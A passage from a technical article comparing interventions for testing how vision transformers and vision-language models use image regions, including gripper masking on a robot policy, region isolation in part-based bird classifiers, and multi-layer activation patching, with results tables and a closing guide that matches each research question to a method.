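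To correct this, they trained a copy of each classifier to match the original's predictions while seeing only some of the patches. For each training picture, they chose how many patches to show, from none to all 196, and picked that many at random. In theory, the best possible copy outputs the original's average prediction over all the pictures that fit the visible patches. If 70% of those pictures showed dogs and 30% foxes, and the original always recognised both, the copy would give "dog" a probability of 0.7.

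However, the experiment now tests the fine-tuned copy instead of the original model. The copy may have learned to rely on patches that the original ignored, so an explanation of its behaviour may not apply to the original. Random training masks also leave scattered holes, so a single large hole may still be unlike what the copy saw in training. For a target of one patch or a small object, it makes sense to test the original model first and fine-tune only if same-sized holes elsewhere change its answers.

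### Hiding a robot's gripper

*Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, June 2026) applies attention masking to a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. One camera sits on the robot's wrist, where the gripper fills much of the view. A model trained with one gripper tends to do worse with another, partly because the images look different.

They use the robot's known shape and joint positions to calculate which pixels show the gripper. The mask covers every patch with more than half its pixels on the gripper, and blocks attention to those patches in every encoder layer and in the language model. They trained the model with this mask on data from a single gripper, then tested it on hardware that was not in the training data. The table gives average task progress in per cent, over 48 trials per entry.

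| Hardware | No mask | Mask with the gripper's own outline | Mask with varied outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gripper | 89.3 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| Second gripper | 69.0 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Another arm and gripper | 69.5 | 77.8 | 86.3 |
| Five-fingered hand | 54.4 | 65.1 | 81.8 |

The mask reduced performance little, if at all, on the original gripper, given standard errors of three to five points. It helped a great deal on the other hardware. Removing the wrist camera was much worse, with progress of 36.5% on the original gripper, so the benefit came from hiding one region and keeping the rest.

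The last two columns show that the mask's outline matters here too. In the version with varied outlines, Piseno and colleagues added random shapes to the mask and cut random holes in it during training. Where a hole would have exposed the gripper, they filled it with pixels from elsewhere in the image. On the five-fingered hand, this raised progress by almost 17 points over training with the gripper's own outline. Both versions hid the gripper's content, so the model must have been sensitive to which positions were missing.

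The rule for choosing which patches to hide is better suited to operating a robot than to running an experiment. It doesn't hide a patch that is 40% gripper, which keeps nearby objects in view but also leaves part of the gripper visible.

### Encoding each region alone

Blocking attention to one region keeps its content out of the others. Isolation blocks attention between all regions, in both directions. The encoder processes each region's patches separately, with their own class token, so no information passes between regions.

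Tomczyk and colleagues used isolation to measure how much classifiers that credit parts of an image depend on mixing. Their audit had already shown that these classifiers often still credit a part after its pixels are removed. They measured accuracy on CUB-200, a set of photos of 200 bird species, first with the trained weights unchanged and then after retraining the last layers under isolation.

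| Classifier | Ordinary | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

The first five lost between 33 and 82 percentage points. SOP, which already encodes groups of features separately, lost only five.

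These losses can come from both missing evidence and the unfamiliarity of isolated parts as input, and retraining helps to separate the two. With retraining, PDiscoFormer regained 29 of its 33 lost points, so most of its initial loss probably came from unfamiliarity. ProtoPFormer regained only 7 of 48, so its parts seem to provide too little evidence without the rest of the bird, at least with that design.

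The choice of regions also matters. ProtoViT's parts cover little of the image, so isolation leaves it with very few pixels. Its accuracy recovered to 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues replaced those parts with their own, which together cover the whole bird.

Retraining can also improve a classifier for reasons unrelated to isolation. PDiscoFormer scored 50.6% on aircraft photographs in its ordinary form and 84.7% after isolation and retraining. Isolation can't have added evidence, so the original training must have been poorly suited to that dataset. Some of the recovery on birds could have the same cause.

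### Letting parts interact only in pairs

A classifier can recover some of the lost interaction without letting tokens mix freely. Tomczyk and colleagues' own model divides a bird into up to six parts and encodes each one alone. For each of the 15 possible pairs, it then takes copies of the two parts' intermediate tokens and passes them together through the last few layers. The score for a species is

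score = Σ (evidence from each part) + Σ (evidence from each pair)

If the head's colour is informative only in combination with the wing's, that evidence counts towards the head–wing pair. The head's own evidence stays the same, because the pair uses copies.

Adding the pairs raised accuracy from 89.2% to 90.0% overall, and by 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs where the individual parts were most ambiguous. Fine-tuning the last layers under isolation raised overall accuracy to 91.9%. The same model with full attention reached 92.6%, so blocking the mixing lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on birds. Across the three datasets with a direct comparison, the drop was at most 3.2 points.

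In return, the evidence credited to a part predicted the effect of removing that part much better. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94, while none of the other classifiers scored above 0.34.

The model can't represent evidence that needs three parts at once. It also discards the background, which may explain why it was slightly less accurate than the best ordinary classifier on STL-10, where sea or sky can help identify a ship or an aircraft. More importantly, it is a new, separately trained model, so it is a good choice for someone who needs trustworthy explanations, but it can't show how an existing model such as LLaVA 1.5 uses a dog's nose.

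### Patching one region through many layers

Activation patching can keep a region's content in place without retraining. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, call their version CAAP. It tests how much a region's tokens can contribute to a classification by themselves:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and on a blank white image, and save the vectors from every layer of both runs.
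2. Choose a patch and its eight neighbours. In the blank run, replace those nine vectors with the ones from the photograph, in every layer from the first to two-thirds of the way through the network (layer 16 of 24).
3. Hold the other patch tokens at their blank values, let the class token attend to the mixture, and record the score for the class.
4. Repeat for every patch to make a map.

Replacing the nine vectors at every layer stops the blank surroundings from overwriting them, and holding the other tokens fixed stops information from the nine from spreading to them. However, the nine vectors come from an ordinary run on the photograph, so they already contain information from other parts of the image. A patch of snow beside a wolf could score highly because its token contains information about the wolf. CAAP therefore tests what the vectors at a position contain, which can differ from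 what the patch shows.

Izadi and colleagues compared a single patch with versions padded by a box radius of 1, a box radius of 2, and a Manhattan radius of 1. All three padded versions gave better results overall than the single patch in the four models they tested. So even a method that controls the mixing in the blank image can still need a radius.

Choosing how many layers to patch involves a similar trade-off. Patching only the early layers transferred too little information about the class, but continuing into the last layers also made the maps less accurate. In those last layers, tokens on the object exchanged less information with each other and more with the background, so their vectors became less specific to their own positions.

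They also compared CAAP with two simpler methods, inserting a 3 by 3 region of pixels into a blank image and deleting one from the photograph. They scored each map by revealing pixels in order of importance, removing them in the same order, and subtracting the average class probability during removal from the average during revealing. Higher scores are better. The differences printed for pixel insertion don't match the two averages they should come from, so the table gives recalculated values.

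| Model | Inserting pixels | Deleting pixels | CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 13.9 | 10.9 | 30.8 |
| CLIP-L | 31.5 | 12.0 | 41.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 29.6 | 20.4 | 37.0 |
| DeiT3-L | 31.2 | 18.8 | 33.3 |

CAAP did best in every model, but its lead over inserting pixels ranged from 17 points in ViT-L to 2 in DeiT3-L. Deleting pixels did worst in all of them, probably because other patches showed the same object. The scoring also relies on removing pixels, so it has some of the problems with blank patches described above.

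### Replacing every image token

The widest possible patch covers the whole image. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used this patch to study pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They ran nine vision-language models on the altered picture and, at one middle layer of the language model, swapped in vectors from a run on a yellow banana. For 100 pictures per model, they counted how often the answer changed from the colour in the picture to the usual one.

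| Positions replaced | Answers that changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The result for all positions is not very informative. Once every vector at a layer comes from the yellow-banana run, later layers have no other input, so the first word of the answer should match that run whatever the layer. The partial swaps are more informative, because they show that the image tokens still determined most of the answers at that layer and that changing only the last token was useless. Later layers could refill the last token from image tokens that still showed a blue banana.

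The comparison is with the last position in the prompt, which isn't part of the image, so it doesn't show that a researcher must always replace every image token. Replacing only the tokens on the banana, perhaps with one ring of padding, might have been enough.

Swapping all the image tokens can also miss copies. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, swapping every position changed 82% of the answers, but swapping only the image tokens changed 57%. The text tokens probably already held enough information about the blue banana to preserve some of the answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found no such gap in the three largest models they tested.

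Replacing all the image tokens at a layer catches every copy of the information within them, near or far, but can't show where in the image those copies are. It is most useful as a first check. If it doesn't change the answer, masking the area around the dog's nose at that layer probably won't either.

### Matching the intervention to the question

Widening the mask is still better when a researcher wants to know which of the encoder's output vectors the language model uses, because blocking attention in the encoder would change those vectors before she could test them. For questions about pixels, removing the patch early is better than looking for the right mask radius later.

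| Question | Intervention | Leaks it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model need these pixels? | Drop the patch tokens before the first layer, or block attention to them in every layer | Outward leak and refill | The hole is unfamiliar and has an outline |
| Does it need them, if the model can't accept missing tokens? | Replace the pixels, with several different fills | Outward leak | The fill is evidence too, and refill remains |
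| Did the encoder copy the content to other tokens? | Let only the target token attend to itself in the encoder, ablate it after the projector, and compare with an ordinary run | Outward leak, in one of the two runs | The encoder runs in an unfamiliar way |
| Which output vectors near the object does the language model use? | Padded mask after the projector | Copies within the radius | Misses distant copies and may erase useful context |
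| How much can a region show by itself? | Isolation, with retraining | Outward leak and refill | Tests a retrained model and loses relations between regions |
| Which positions hold enough evidence for a class? | Patch a small region through many layers of a blank run | Both, within the blank run | The vectors already contain content from elsewhere |
| Does the answer still depend on the image tokens at this layer? | Replace all the image tokens | All copies in image tokens | No spatial precision, and copies in text tokens remain |
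| How can a deployed model ignore a region? | Block attention in every layer and train with varied outlines | Outward leak and refill | Needs training and an accurate mask |
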